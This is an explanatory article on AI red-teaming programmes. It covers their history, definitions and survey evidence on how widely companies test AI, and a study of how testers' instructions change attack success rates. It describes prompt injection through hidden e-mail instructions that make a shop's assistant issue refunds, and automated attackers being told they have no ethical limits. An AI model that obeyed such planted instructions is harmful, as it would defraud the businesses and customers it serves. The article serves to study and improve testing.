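# AI red-teaming programmes: why their scope varies, and whether they catch systemic risk or become security theatre

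## What AI red teaming is and what it is accused of

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail in the ways an adversary or a careless user might. A tester may try to coax a chatbot into giving instructions for a weapon, or trick an office assistant into forwarding private mail. AI laboratories do this before they release a model, and so do many companies that build products on those models. Developers cite the results as evidence of care, and governments have written the practice into policy. Critics say much of it is security theatre that reassures regulators and customers but does little to reduce the danger.

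Which description fits a programme depends on details the term "red teaming" does not specify: what the testers may access, how long they have, who decides whether an attack worked, and what the company does afterwards.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to the Prussian army of the early nineteenth century, whose officers played a tabletop war game with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Other accounts trace the colour to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in American Cold War simulations. The US military formally used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Appointing an official opponent is a much older practice. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions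 the Devil's Advocate, whose job in the Catholic Church from the thirteenth century was to argue against candidates for sainthood.

People have long disagreed about how much the term "red teaming" covers. In common military usage, it means looking at a problem from the adversary's side, as a book review from NDU Press (2017) points out. The Defense Science Board, a panel advising the Pentagon, preferred a wider definition in 2003. Its report *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* counted devil's advocacy as well as playing the enemy, because both challenge an organisation's norms.

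Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems and report weaknesses that needed repair. In the 1990s, companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. Later tests also included attempts to enter buildings and deceive staff, because a real intruder would be unlikely to attack only software.

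Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or sound, broadened the term again. Testers still check security, but they also provoke a model into hateful, false or dangerous answers, and the "attacker" may be an ordinary user who meant no harm. In August 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers did this to the leading language models at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. People who do the work for a living describe it in different ways. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming practice, testers at outsourcing firms described simulating adversaries to detect technical risks, while other practitioners compared the job to content moderation or to standing guard.

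### What the 2023 executive order defined

The best-known official definition of AI red teaming comes from *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 3(d) defined the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in AI. The system's developers often take part, and the setting is often a controlled one. Under this definition, dedicated teams most often do the testing, using adversarial methods to look for flaws such as discriminatory outputs, "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" and risks of misuse.

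The words "often" and "most often" make this definition much looser. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* notes that the definition reaches beyond security and does not strictly require an adversarial attack. It could cover two employees spending an afternoon typing rude questions from a prepared list into a chatbot, as well as a three-month campaign by outside specialists with access to the model's internals.

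Feffer and colleagues write that a regulator would still need to know which risks red teaming can catch, who besides the developer should take part and with what resources, how testers should record and report what they find, and whether the exercise is enough on its own to judge a system safe. The 2023 order told federal agencies to write guidance, which might have closed some of these gaps. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). A later order, number 14409, sets up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, and companies that join may be asked about their red-teaming results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Writers on the subject still use the 2023 wording as a working definition, although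 it no longer has legal force.

### Penetration tests, benchmarks and audits

People often use "red teaming" for three other kinds of testing, and a company that has done one of them may say it has "red-teamed" its product.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system by getting round its security features. A red team imitates a real adversary and pursues that adversary's goal by whatever route works, which may or may not include breaking in. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats this imitation as the defining feature of red teaming, which would exclude a fair amount of what AI companies call red teaming.

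A benchmark tests every model on the same fixed set of questions and scores the answers by a fixed rule, so the scores are comparable and describe typical performance on those questions. Red teamers look for the worst case and adapt each question based on the model's last answer. They can therefore find failures nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but their results are hard to compare.

An audit checks a system or organisation against criteria set beforehand. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one makes people less willing to disclose weaknesses. An engineer who expects to be graded has a reason not to mention the part of the system that worries her. An auditor can still examine a red-team programme, for instance by checking whether the company fixed the problems its testers reported.

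### A shop's assistant, and the vocabulary of a test

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant built on a language model that it rents from an AI company. The assistant reads incoming e-mail, looks up orders in the shop's database and issues refunds up to a set amount without human approval. The stakes are modest, but a company can be held legally responsible even when its chatbot only gives wrong information. Gillespie and colleagues note that this happened to Air Canada in 2024, after its support chatbot made an incorrect claim.

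The shop's testers first need a *threat model*, a description of who might cause harm, how, with what resources and to whom. One threat model for the assistant is a patient fraudster with a list of stolen order numbers. Another is an honest customer whose muddled complaint leads the assistant to refund the wrong order. These require different tests, and a team that looks only for "harmful behaviour" may prepare for neither.

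*Scope* is the set of systems, components and kinds of harm that a test covers. *Depth* is how much skill, time, access and persistence the testers bring to whatever is in scope. A test can be deep but narrow, such as a month of expert attack on the chat window alone, or broad but shallow, such as an hour spent probing every connected system. Depth also affects which harms testers find. In some of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers with little time kept returning to the risk area where bad outputs were easy to produce, and may have left harder areas untested.

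In *manual red teaming*, people devise the attacks. They may be specialists or a crowd of untrained workers. Anthropic once enlisted several hundred such workers, told them to "make the AI behave badly", and later published the 38,961 attacks that resulted. In *automated red teaming*, a program, usually another language model, generates attacks by the thousand. Each automated attack costs little, but the method is limited by the data behind it. Feffer and colleagues point out that the classifiers used to spot offensive replies learn from existing datasets, which cover only certain types of offence. It may be sensible to combine the methods, with a person finding a new trick and a program trying hundreds of variations.

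A *judge*, which can be a person or a model, then decides whether each attempt succeeded. A judge that reads only the conversation can misjudge the outcome. If the assistant writes "I have refunded your order" but the payment system shows no refund, the judge will count a theft that never happened. It will also miss a real theft if the assistant politely refuses in the chat but the payment system shows a refund.

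The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, under stated conditions, that produce the unwanted behaviour:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Twelve improper refunds in 1,000 attempts is a rate of 1.2%, but the risk also depends on how many attempts a fraudster can make. If each attempt has an independent 1.2% chance of success, a fraudster who can try 100 times has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.012)^100, or about 70%, of getting at least one refund. If the shop locks an account after three tries, the chance of getting one from a single account is under 4%.

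Suppose the testers find that an e-mail with a hidden line of instructions makes the assistant pay out. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as if its operator had written it. The shop adds a filter. If the testers save the original e-mail and rerun it after every change to the model, the filter or the refund tool, they have a *regression test*, which shows whether a known failure has come back. An *adaptive attack* is a harder test, because the tester studies the filter and rewrites the e-mail to get past it. Passing the regression test is weak evidence that the filter will survive an adaptive attack.

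The shop could buy either of the exercises below, and in both cases tell its customers that it had red-teamed its assistant.

| | Narrow exercise | Broad exercise |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers attack | The language model, through a chat window | The model together with the mailbox, order database, refund tool and the staff who handle exceptions |
| Threat model | A rude or curious customer | A refund fraudster, a confused customer, an outsider who plants instructions in an e-mail |
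| What counts as a failure | Offensive text, or an invented refund policy | Money paid wrongly, one customer's address shown to another, fraud that staff fail to notice |
| What the judge examines | The conversation | The conversation, the refund ledger and the access logs |
| What it leaves out | Everything the assistant can do besides talk | Failures that the shop shares with other users of the same model |

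The broad exercise costs more and requires a working copy of the shop's systems with no real money in them. The narrow exercise might be enough for an assistant that could only answer questions about opening hours, but using it to support a claim about the assistant that handles refunds is a problem.

### Where "security theatre" comes from

The phrase "security theatre" comes from Bruce Schneier, a computer-security specialist. In *Entries Tagged "security theater"*, an archive of his blog posts, he dates it to 2003, when Americans were living with the security measures that followed the September 11 attacks. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) defines it as measures that make people feel more secure "without doing anything to actually improve their security". One of his examples is the National Guard troops who stood in US airports after the attacks with no bullets in their guns.

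Schneier has also defended security theatre, within limits. His *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) describes the electronic ankle tags that hospitals put on newborn babies. He put the risk of abduction at about 1 in 375,000, so the tags could prevent very little, but they calmed frightened parents at low cost. On this view, reassurance does some good when people are more afraid than the facts warrant. This defence is hard to apply to AI. The hospital knew its abduction rate, but an AI developer runs a red-team exercise largely because it does not know how often its system will fail. Without real testing, nobody can say that the public's fear is excessive.

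Feffer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the phrase "security theatre" to AI red teaming offered as a cure for every risk. A workable test for whether an exercise deserves the label is whether its outcome would ever change a decision or reduce a harm. The shop's manager could apply this test before the exercise starts by asking what result would make her postpone the launch, lower the refund limit or pay for a repair. If no result would, the exercise is theatre however skilled the attackers are. An exercise that finds nothing can pass if a bad result would have had consequences, while one that produces a report of 300 flaws fails if nobody is assigned to them. Majumdar and colleagues apply a similar standard when they call red teaming "performative" unless the organisation tracks the findings, ranks them, acts on them and checks the repairs. They do not ask the organisation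 to fix everything, and a considered decision to accept a risk still counts as a decision under the test.

A military case shows how the test works and where it gets awkward. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) draws on interviews and the official report to reconstruct the $250 million American war game of the same name, held in the summer of 2002. The red team, under the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, struck first and sank 19 US ships in perhaps ten minutes. The controllers refloated the ships, then forbade the red team to fire on arriving troop aircraft and ordered it to leave its air defences in the open. Officials announced afterwards that the exercise had validated every major concept under trial, but the command conceded in its own report, made public only years later, that the end had been "scripted".

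The exercise fails the test as a trial of those concepts, because the controllers had ruled out an unwelcome answer. Yet B. B. Bell, the general whose fleet was sunk, took the defeat seriously and by his own estimate went on to direct the formation of at least 20 red teams, and Zenko calls the whole affair highly useful. The test therefore has to name the decision in question, because an exercise can be theatre for the people who commissioned it and still teach those who took part.

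### What people mean by "systemic"

Critics also say that red teaming misses "systemic" risk, a word with at least three meanings in this debate.

*System-level risk* arises from a model's connections to tools, data, people or other agents, not from the model alone. Sinha and colleagues note that a system can be vulnerable even when each of its components is safe, because of how they interact. In the case of the shop's assistant, reading e-mail is harmless on its own, and so is a refund tool that only the shop can operate. But if a model that may follow instructions in the e-mail connects the two, a stranger can send an e-mail that triggers a refund. The broad exercise in the table could find this vulnerability.

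*Correlated failure* means many organisations failing together because they share a model, a supplier or a test method. Suppose a thousand shops rent the same model, and the same prompt unlocks refunds in all of them. Each shop may have decided it could bear its own loss, but none has reason to estimate the total loss if all thousand are hit on the same weekend. If they also bought their red teaming from one vendor that uses the same library of attacks for every client, their tests all miss the same attacks. A single shop could test its own assistant thoroughly and still learn almost nothing about the risk of all the shops failing together.

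*Systemic risk* has a narrower meaning in the EU's AI Act than in everyday speech. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which can do many kinds of task and serve as the basis for other companies' products. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be a risk that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", from the model's maker through the businesses that build on it. A fraudulent refund at one shop falls well outside this definition, but a dangerous capability in the model that the shop rents could meet it. The Act makes the model's provider, rather than the shop, responsible for assessing that risk.

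## What company surveys show about scope, depth and retesting

Companies rarely publish what their red teams attacked, how long they spent, or what happened to the flaws they found. Most figures on how widely businesses test their AI come from surveys of managers, which security vendors and consultancies usually run or pay for. These surveys cover companies that use AI, like the shop with the refund assistant, but barely cover the laboratories that build the models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from a Stanford University institute, the laboratories do red-team their models but rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

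There are a fair number of published figures on the scope of testing, few on its depth, and almost none on whether anyone reran an old attack after a repair. This reflects the fact that managers find it easier to count how many of their company's AI systems have been tested than to judge how good the tests were.

### How many AI systems companies test

The most direct figures on scope come from HackerOne (2026), a company that sells AI red teaming and runs programmes in which outside researchers look for flaws in clients' software. In January and February 2026, it surveyed 303 security leaders who helped track, manage or test AI at organisations with at least $250 million in revenue in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore or Germany. Gautam's *Advancing AI Red Teaming* reports that 37% of the respondents worked in technology and another 16% in banking, finance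 and insurance. Because the sample consists of large firms, many from industries with long experience of security testing, the results probably don't represent organisations such as small manufacturers or school districts.

Of these leaders, 94% said they ran more AI and machine-learning systems than a year before, and 66% said they formally tested 61% or more of their systems. HackerOne called the 28-point difference between these two figures an "AI Security Gap".

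Subtracting the 66% from the 94% has no clear meaning. The 94% are companies whose stock of AI systems grew, whether from two to three or from 20 to 200. The 66% are companies that test more than a certain share of their systems. At least 60% of the sample must belong to both groups, since the two figures add up to 160%. If every company tested every system, the gap would be minus six points. The gap would also shrink if companies stopped adding systems, even if none of them tested anything more.

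The research page for the same survey, HackerOne's *The Expanding AI Attack Surface*, gives a more sensible definition, under which a company falls into the coverage gap if it tests 60% or less of its AI systems. The better figure to quote is therefore about 34% of the sample, or roughly 103 companies.

Even this figure depends on each company knowing which AI systems it uses. Only 55% of respondents said they fully track "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff adopt without approval. A company that lists ten systems and tests seven will report 70% coverage. If its staff also use five unlisted tools, its true coverage is seven of 15, or 47%, and the company falls in the gap without knowing it.

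### Two readings of the 89% figure

IT Brief New Zealand's *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (2026) gives two meanings for another of the survey's figures. The article opens with the claim that 89% of organisations lack comprehensive testing for AI, but later states that 89% of security leaders in the coverage gap reported AI-related attacks or vulnerabilities in the past year.

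HackerOne's original announcement supports only the second reading, but its headline was misleading. According to the headline, 89% of organisations "that lack testing" reported "more frequent" attacks. Those organisations may test as much as 60% of their systems, and the announcement gives no figure for how often any organisation was attacked.

The correct version is also less striking than it sounds, because 84% of all respondents reported an attack or vulnerability. If the rate was 89% in 34% of the sample, it must have been about 81% in the other 66%. Companies that test little and companies that test a lot therefore differ by about eight percentage points. With some 100 companies in one group and 200 in the other, chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in ten, even in a properly random sample.

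HackerOne also reports that companies testing 91% or more of their systems were 16% less likely to report an incident than companies with lower coverage, "demonstrating that coverage reduces likelihood". (Its research page gives the same 16% figure for companies that test "most systems", a lower bar.) A single survey cannot demonstrate this, because having few AI systems could explain both the high coverage and the lower incident rate. A company with two systems can test both more easily than a company with ten can test all of its own, and it gives attackers fewer targets.

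The question also combines attacks with vulnerabilities, which could bias the result in the opposite direction. Testing is one of the main ways a company finds vulnerabilities, so diligent testers should report more of them. If they still report slightly fewer incidents, the benefit of testing may be larger than the survey suggests. Checking this would require separate figures for flaws that testers found and attacks that did damage.

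HackerOne found that companies in the gap spent 70% more a year on repairs than those testing nearly everything. It also found that companies with eight to ten AI systems had 2.4 times the attack costs of companies with two, and took this as a sign that risk "compounds" as companies add systems. Those companies had four to five times as many systems, though, so their attack costs per system were 40% to 52% lower. They still paid more in total, but the figures do not show risk growing faster than the number of systems.

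### Red teaming by sector

HackerOne asked about formal testing in general, while Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling and logging the movement of sensitive data, asked specifically about red teaming. For its *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025), Kiteworks worked with the market-research firm Centiment to survey 225 leaders in security, IT, compliance and risk across ten industries and eight regions in the last quarter of 2025. Of these leaders, 97% worked at organisations with 1,000 or more employees.

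Across the whole sample, 24% had "AI red-teaming" in place. The best-known result is the 6% for schools and universities, from the education edition of Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk*. The manufacturing edition gives 7% for manufacturers, compared with 55% in defence and security, 34% in technology and 30% in financial services.

The order of the sectors is plausible, since defence organisations have used red teams for decades and banks routinely employ penetration testers. The exact percentages are less reliable, because Kiteworks had only 17 respondents from education and 27 from manufacturing. The 6% figure for education represents one organisation, and the 7% for manufacturing represents two. If the 17 were a random sample of their sector, the 95% confidence interval for the share of education organisations that red-team AI would run from well under 1% to about 29%, which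 includes the 24% average for all sectors. The same calculation for manufacturing gives a range from about 1% to 24%. These samples are too small to show that either sector is behind, although both may well be.

One organisation's answer has nonetheless become the basis for claims about the whole education sector. Kiteworks wrote that 94% of educational institutions "never" conduct red-team testing, but that figure represents 16 respondents who did not report the practice, which doesn't show that they had never done it. Kiteworks also contrasted the sector's 35% rate of bias and fairness audits with a "6% testing rate" for fairness, although its own table lists 18% of education respondents as doing bias testing. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* then reported in its headline that only 6% of "student-facing systems" are tested. The survey counted organisations, not systems,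 so a university that red-teamed one chatbot out of 40 would have counted as a yes.

Comparing organisations by regulation is more useful than comparing them by sector because the groups are larger. According to Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security Forecast Findings*, 61% of organisations affected by the EU AI Act had not red-teamed their AI, compared with 84% of those not affected. Kiteworks credits the Act with creating a two-tier market. The Act may have had that effect, but companies that sell into Europe may also be larger and have more lawyers and bigger security budgets, and the published comparison does not separate these influences.

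Kiteworks' *WEF Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, a summary of the World Economic Forum's 2026 cybersecurity survey, reports that roughly a third of organisations have no process for validating AI security before deployment. So about two-thirds have some process, while 66% of HackerOne's sample formally test most of their systems and 24% of Kiteworks' sample red-team their AI. The samples differ, so these figures can't be subtracted from one another, but they are consistent with many companies checking their AI in some way and far fewer attacking it. For example, a security questionnaire might count as a validation process but would not count as red-teaming.

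### How thorough the tests are

Managers who answered yes to these questions might have meant very different things. HackerOne's announcement does not define "formally test", and Kiteworks does not print its question or define red teaming. The shop from the previous section could have answered yes after either the narrow exercise, which tested its assistant only in the chat window, or the broad one, which included the refund tool.

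Prices suggest how widely these exercises vary. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, a 2025 post by an analyst at the research firm, advises buyers to expect to pay $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for an assessment of the "full stack", which includes the servers, software connections and development process around the model. These figures are an analyst's price guide, not a survey result, and the post promotes a report that Forrester sells. Still, with an eightfold difference in price, buyers at the two ends are probably not getting the same thing. Forrester adds that infrastructure, software connections and the systems that build and release code often go untested because of the cost.

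The prices also show why a company might trade depth for scope. Suppose a company has ten AI systems, at the top of HackerOne's larger group, and Forrester's prices apply to one system at a time. Giving all ten the cheapest test once would cost $250,000, while full assessments of all ten would cost $2 million. With $400,000, the company could fully assess two systems, or give all ten the cheapest test and have $150,000 left over. A survey that asks what share of systems it tests would record 20% coverage for the first option and 100% for the second, whichever was the better use of the money.

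Companies face this choice because their budgets are limited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* includes a survey that its editors ran with the consultancy McKinsey. Most respondents with revenue below $1 billion expected to invest less than $5 million in responsible AI, which has to cover specialist staff, technical systems and legal advice as well as any testing. Among companies with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more.

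McKinsey also published this research under its own name, as *State of AI trust in 2026*, so the two publications count as one survey. The survey covered about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Oriserve's *McKinsey’s 2026 AI Trust Survey Discovery*. CBOT's *The New Priority of the Agentic Age* describes the respondents as executives responsible for AI governance and risk. They came from several regions, but not China.

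Its main result is a maturity score on a scale from one to four. Companies at level one have developed basic practices for responsible AI, and those at level two are integrating them. At level three all the necessary practices are in place, and at level four they are comprehensive and fully working. The average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year. Oriserve reports that only about 30% of organisations reached level three or higher in strategy, governance and the control of AI agents. The score covers much more than testing, so a company could raise it by writing policies and appointing a committee.

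The survey's closest evidence on depth comes from its questions about risk. In 2025, 72% of respondents considered cybersecurity a relevant AI risk and 61% said they were actively mitigating it. For inaccurate output, the figures were 74% and 71%. Stanford HAI's charts do not break mitigation down by method, and none reports a result for red teaming. When asked what held back responsible AI, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training, 48% budgets and 38% technical limitations. These answers fit with shallow testing, since deep tests need skilled people and money, but they concern responsible AI as a whole.

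The consultancy BCG does publish the wording of its question. With the expert network GLG, it surveyed 302 people for a study of security chiefs in March 2026, and asked which capabilities each organisation was "actively applying" to protect its AI systems, AI agents or non-human identities. The base for that question was 70 people, less than a quarter of the sample. BCG concludes that most organisations have adopted minimal AI-specific controls. The question concerns controls a company is applying now, so a one-off red-team exercise last year might not count.

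### Whether anyone reruns old attacks

The closest thing to a finding on retesting is Gautam's statement that fewer than half of security teams test continuously for prompt injection. He cites HackerOne's research but gives no exact percentage. "Continuously" could mean after every change, every week, or whenever an automated scanner runs, so a team that tests thoroughly before each release might truthfully say it doesn't test continuously.

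In the Kiteworks survey, 18% of respondents also reported a "red-teaming cadence". This presumably means red teaming on a regular schedule, since the figure is lower than the 24% for red teaming. If so, about three-quarters of the organisations that red-team AI do it on a schedule. But Kiteworks does not define the term, and in its manufacturing edition it takes a 7% score on "cadence" to mean that the other 93% have never run an exercise.

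Neither question covers regression tests, which rerun known failures. Suppose that in April the shop added its filter against the e-mail with hidden instructions. The testers then run a fresh batch of attacks every month, but nobody resends the original e-mail. In September the shop switches to a newer model, and the old attack works again. The shop would still count as a good performer in both surveys, because it tests continuously and has a red-teaming cadence.

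None of these surveys includes published results on regression testing or on the share of successful attacks that companies retried after a fix. The table shows what each one does cover.

| Survey | Sample | Scope | Depth | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | 303 security leaders, early 2026 | 66% formally test 61% or more of their AI systems | No figure for time, skill or access | Fewer than half test continuously for prompt injection |
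| Kiteworks, first survey | 225 leaders, late 2025 | 24% red-team their AI | None | 18% have a "red-teaming cadence" |
| Kiteworks, second survey | 459 professionals, spring 2026 | No red-teaming item in its maturity scores | None | None |
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey | About 500 organisations, around the end of 2025 | No red-teaming result | Maturity of 2.3 out of 4, for responsible AI in general | None |
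| BCG and GLG | 302 respondents, March 2026 | AI security controls in use, from a base of 70 | None | None |

*2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2026), Kiteworks' second survey, returns to the predictions from the first and scores organisations on 11 security controls and 19 AI-governance capabilities. The lists include emergency shut-off switches, access logs and a process for rolling back a deployment, but leave out red teaming and the retesting of repairs. The survey therefore can't show whether the 24% has risen or whether other education organisations have joined the one in the first survey. Testing firms hold records that bear more directly on repairs, such as the data Cobalt collects from its own penetration tests, but those describe clients who had already paid for a test.

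### The SANS figure counts something else

SANS Institute (2026), which trains security professionals, reported in July 2026 that 61% of practitioners were doing red teaming, up from 33% in 2025. This is weaker evidence that companies have taken up AI red teaming than it first appears.

The 61% figure is the share of practitioners who "use AI in red team work", so AI is the tester's tool and need not be the thing under test. The figure includes a consultant who uses a language model to draft a fake invoice and trick a client's accounts department, even if the client owns no AI, but excludes a specialist who spends a month attacking a bank's chatbot by hand. Some people do both, but the published figure doesn't show how many.

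The SANS survey is a reasonable source for the question it does address. It polled 536 practitioners worldwide and separately surveyed 57 senior security leaders. Its 14 sponsors included Google, Microsoft and several security vendors. Only 27% of practitioners described their use of AI as mature production, so even the use of AI as a hacking tool may be less established than the 61% figure suggests.

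Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025), a survey report that Google commissioned, can be misread in the same way. It lists red teaming, threat detection and incident response among the tasks for which security teams have adopted AI. Anyone who searches survey reports for "AI" and "red teaming" will find these figures first, but they cover the use of AI for security tasks and should not be used to estimate how many companies attack their own AI systems.

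### How far to trust the answers

All these surveys rely on managers describing their own organisations, and managers may not know the answers. In the second Kiteworks survey, 49% of respondents could not name their company's main platform for collecting security logs without asking a colleague, and 41% could not name the standard that auditors hold the company to. Respondents who don't know such basic facts about their company's security are unlikely to know whether a contractor reran earlier attacks.

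Kiteworks reasonably concludes that confidence is a poor guide to maturity. It claims to avoid this problem by scoring specific controls, which "either exist or they do not". But it relies on respondents to say whether a control exists, and it acknowledges in its description of the method that all the findings are self-reported. Precise questions do help, since "Do you have a shut-off switch?" leaves less room for optimism than "How mature is your governance?", but an answer alone cannot confirm that the control exists.

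Undefined words probably do more damage than overconfidence. Take the apparently simple matter of how many companies have had an AI incident:

- 8%, according to Stanford HAI and McKinsey, using a definition from the OECD under which an AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm.
- 64% of organisations that have deployed AI, according to Kiteworks.
- 84%, according to HackerOne, which counts any AI-related attack or vulnerability.

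The samples differ, and HackerOne's consists of people whose job is to find problems, but a tenfold difference is too large for sampling alone to explain. A flaw that a tester finds and an engineer repairs the next day counts in the HackerOne figure but should not count in the OECD one.

Changes in wording can also distort comparisons over time. Kiteworks's first survey found that 33% of organisations lacked "evidence-quality" audit trails, the records that let investigators reconstruct what a system did. Its second found that 67% lacked "tamper-evident" ones. A third of large organisations are unlikely to have lost their audit trails in about six months. The first survey also found that only 25% had "immutable" audit trails, so most of the apparent decline may come from the change in wording. "Red teaming" can be defined at least as loosely as "audit trail", so a rise or fall in its reported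 use between surveys could also reflect a change in wording.

Neither HackerOne nor Kiteworks gives a response rate in its method note, so readers cannot tell whether companies with an active interest in AI security were more likely to take part. Kiteworks says it used AI to analyse the data and help write the report, and warns that this can introduce errors.

Some of the companies that pay for these surveys sell what the findings recommend. HackerOne sells continuous testing, and its chief executive concluded from the survey that companies need continuous testing. *From Guardrails to Proof*, by Singh and Bozdemir, uses the finding about prompt injection to launch a HackerOne product that tests for prompt injection. The post also states that 40% of organisations have experienced prompt injection or a similar bypass, but its notes describe two surveys, one of 303 security leaders and one of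 99 HackerOne customers, and do not specify which produced the figure. Kiteworks sells products for controlling the movement of data, and it found that companies need better control of that movement.

Probably no one without a commercial interest would have paid to question 303 security leaders. That interest is more likely to affect which questions a company asks and how it describes the answers than whether its figures are accurate. HackerOne led with the "gap", but it could have led with the equally true and more encouraging finding that two-thirds of large companies formally test most of their AI systems.

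## Why programmes differ so much

Some of the variation behind those survey answers is justified. The laboratory that built the underlying model has a very good reason to pay a chemist to test it with questions about nerve agents, but the shop with the refund assistant has little reason to do so. The shop's programme can sensibly be smaller and cheaper, and focus mostly on the risks of losing money and leaking customers' addresses.

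Other variation is arbitrary. Suppose two teams test whether a shop's AI assistant can be tricked into giving improper refunds. One gives its testers a page of sample tricks, and the other gives them a single line asking them to find problems. If the first team reports that 22% of attempts succeeded and the second reports 14%, the shop can learn nothing about its assistant from the difference. A manager who saw only one report would not know that the other result was possible.

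Outsiders can rarely tell which differences between programmes are justified and which are arbitrary, because companies vary the product, the testers and the method all at once. To tell them apart, researchers need to keep the system and the harm the same while changing something else. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* by varying the instructions that testers receive.

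### What testers are told to do

Feffer and colleagues first collected 228 published exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. An earlier review of case studies, by some of the same researchers, had already found that red teaming lacks a common structure. This time they looked only at the instructions given to testers, so they left out fixed jailbreak prompts and attacks that work directly on a model's internals, which have no such instructions.

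The instructions differed in thirteen ways, including their length, how narrowly they named an area of risk, whether they gave examples, and whether they defined harm. They also differed in the expertise they asked for, the system under attack and how testers reached it, the rules of conduct, and the tester's role. The other differences were in how attempts were evaluated, the format of the results, limits on time or queries, whether testers worked at the same time, and what they got in return.

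Red-teaming programmes vary widely in the time and instructions they give testers. Anthropic's crowdworkers had about half an hour, while testers in another exercise had two weeks. Meta also limited each message to 30 words. Some instructions list several categories of harm with criteria for each, while others don't define harm at all.

Human and automated attackers also receive nearly opposite rules of conduct. One set of instructions barred security professionals from deleting data or taking services offline, but required them to document whether they could. Automated attackers are often told they have no ethical or legal limits, probably because a safety-trained model might otherwise refuse the job.

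Much of this variation is reasonable. Testing a medical system calls for clinicians, and a test on live servers needs rules against destroying them. But two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same harm may share almost no instructions, as Feffer and colleagues point out, and that is harder to defend. They reviewed only published work, and some of the reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

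### The experiment with 22,500 attacks

For the second part of the study, the researchers took five real sets of instructions, ranging from 73 to 373 words, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security firm Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) and at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named physical harm in general, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed added a request for instructions for making ricin, a poison.

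Five templates, three harms and three levels of detail make 45 sets of instructions. GLM-4.7-Flash, the same model that rewrote the instructions, then produced 100 attack prompts from each set. It refined these with PAIR, an established method in which the attacker reads the target's reply and revises its prompt. The researchers ran all 4,500 attacks against five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500. Another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each response on a scale from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The attacker, the refining method and the judge stayed the same throughout. Some responses failed for technical reasons, leaving 20,812 to analyse.

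| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail: broad / narrower / narrower with a specific request | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Examples: included / absent | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: included / absent | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The largest gap was between attackers whose instructions included examples, which succeeded in about 22% of attempts, and those without examples, which succeeded in about 14%. Attackers given definitions succeeded less often than those without them. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may prompt a refusal.

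The recovery at the most detailed level comes entirely from psychological harm, where the success rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. For autonomy and physical harm, the rate only fell. The drop was steepest where a target was well guarded. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, physical-harm attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and about 5% of the time with more specific ones. A request that mentions ricin is easy for a well-trained model to recognise. A tester who concluded from the 5% figure that the model was safe from physical misuse would have tested only the requests it recognises most easily.

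Detail itself may not have caused these changes, because the harm changed along with it. The broad version of "autonomy harm" was about taking decisions away from people, the narrower version was about copyright, and the most detailed one asked for a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. Each harm also had only one request at the most detailed level. The experiment shows that these choices affected the results, but it can't show that specific instructions generally work worse than broad ones.

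Instructions also changed what the attacker tried to do. One comparison varied the length of the instructions but kept the same target model and the same harm, misuse of intellectual property. With short instructions, the attacker posed as a consultant and asked for a game in the style of *Cyberpunk 2077*. With long ones, it posed as a security researcher and asked for a script to get past the login of a private API, an interface that lets programs use a service. A report would list both attacks as tests for intellectual-property harm, although the second looks more like a test for computer crime.

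### How much the wording mattered

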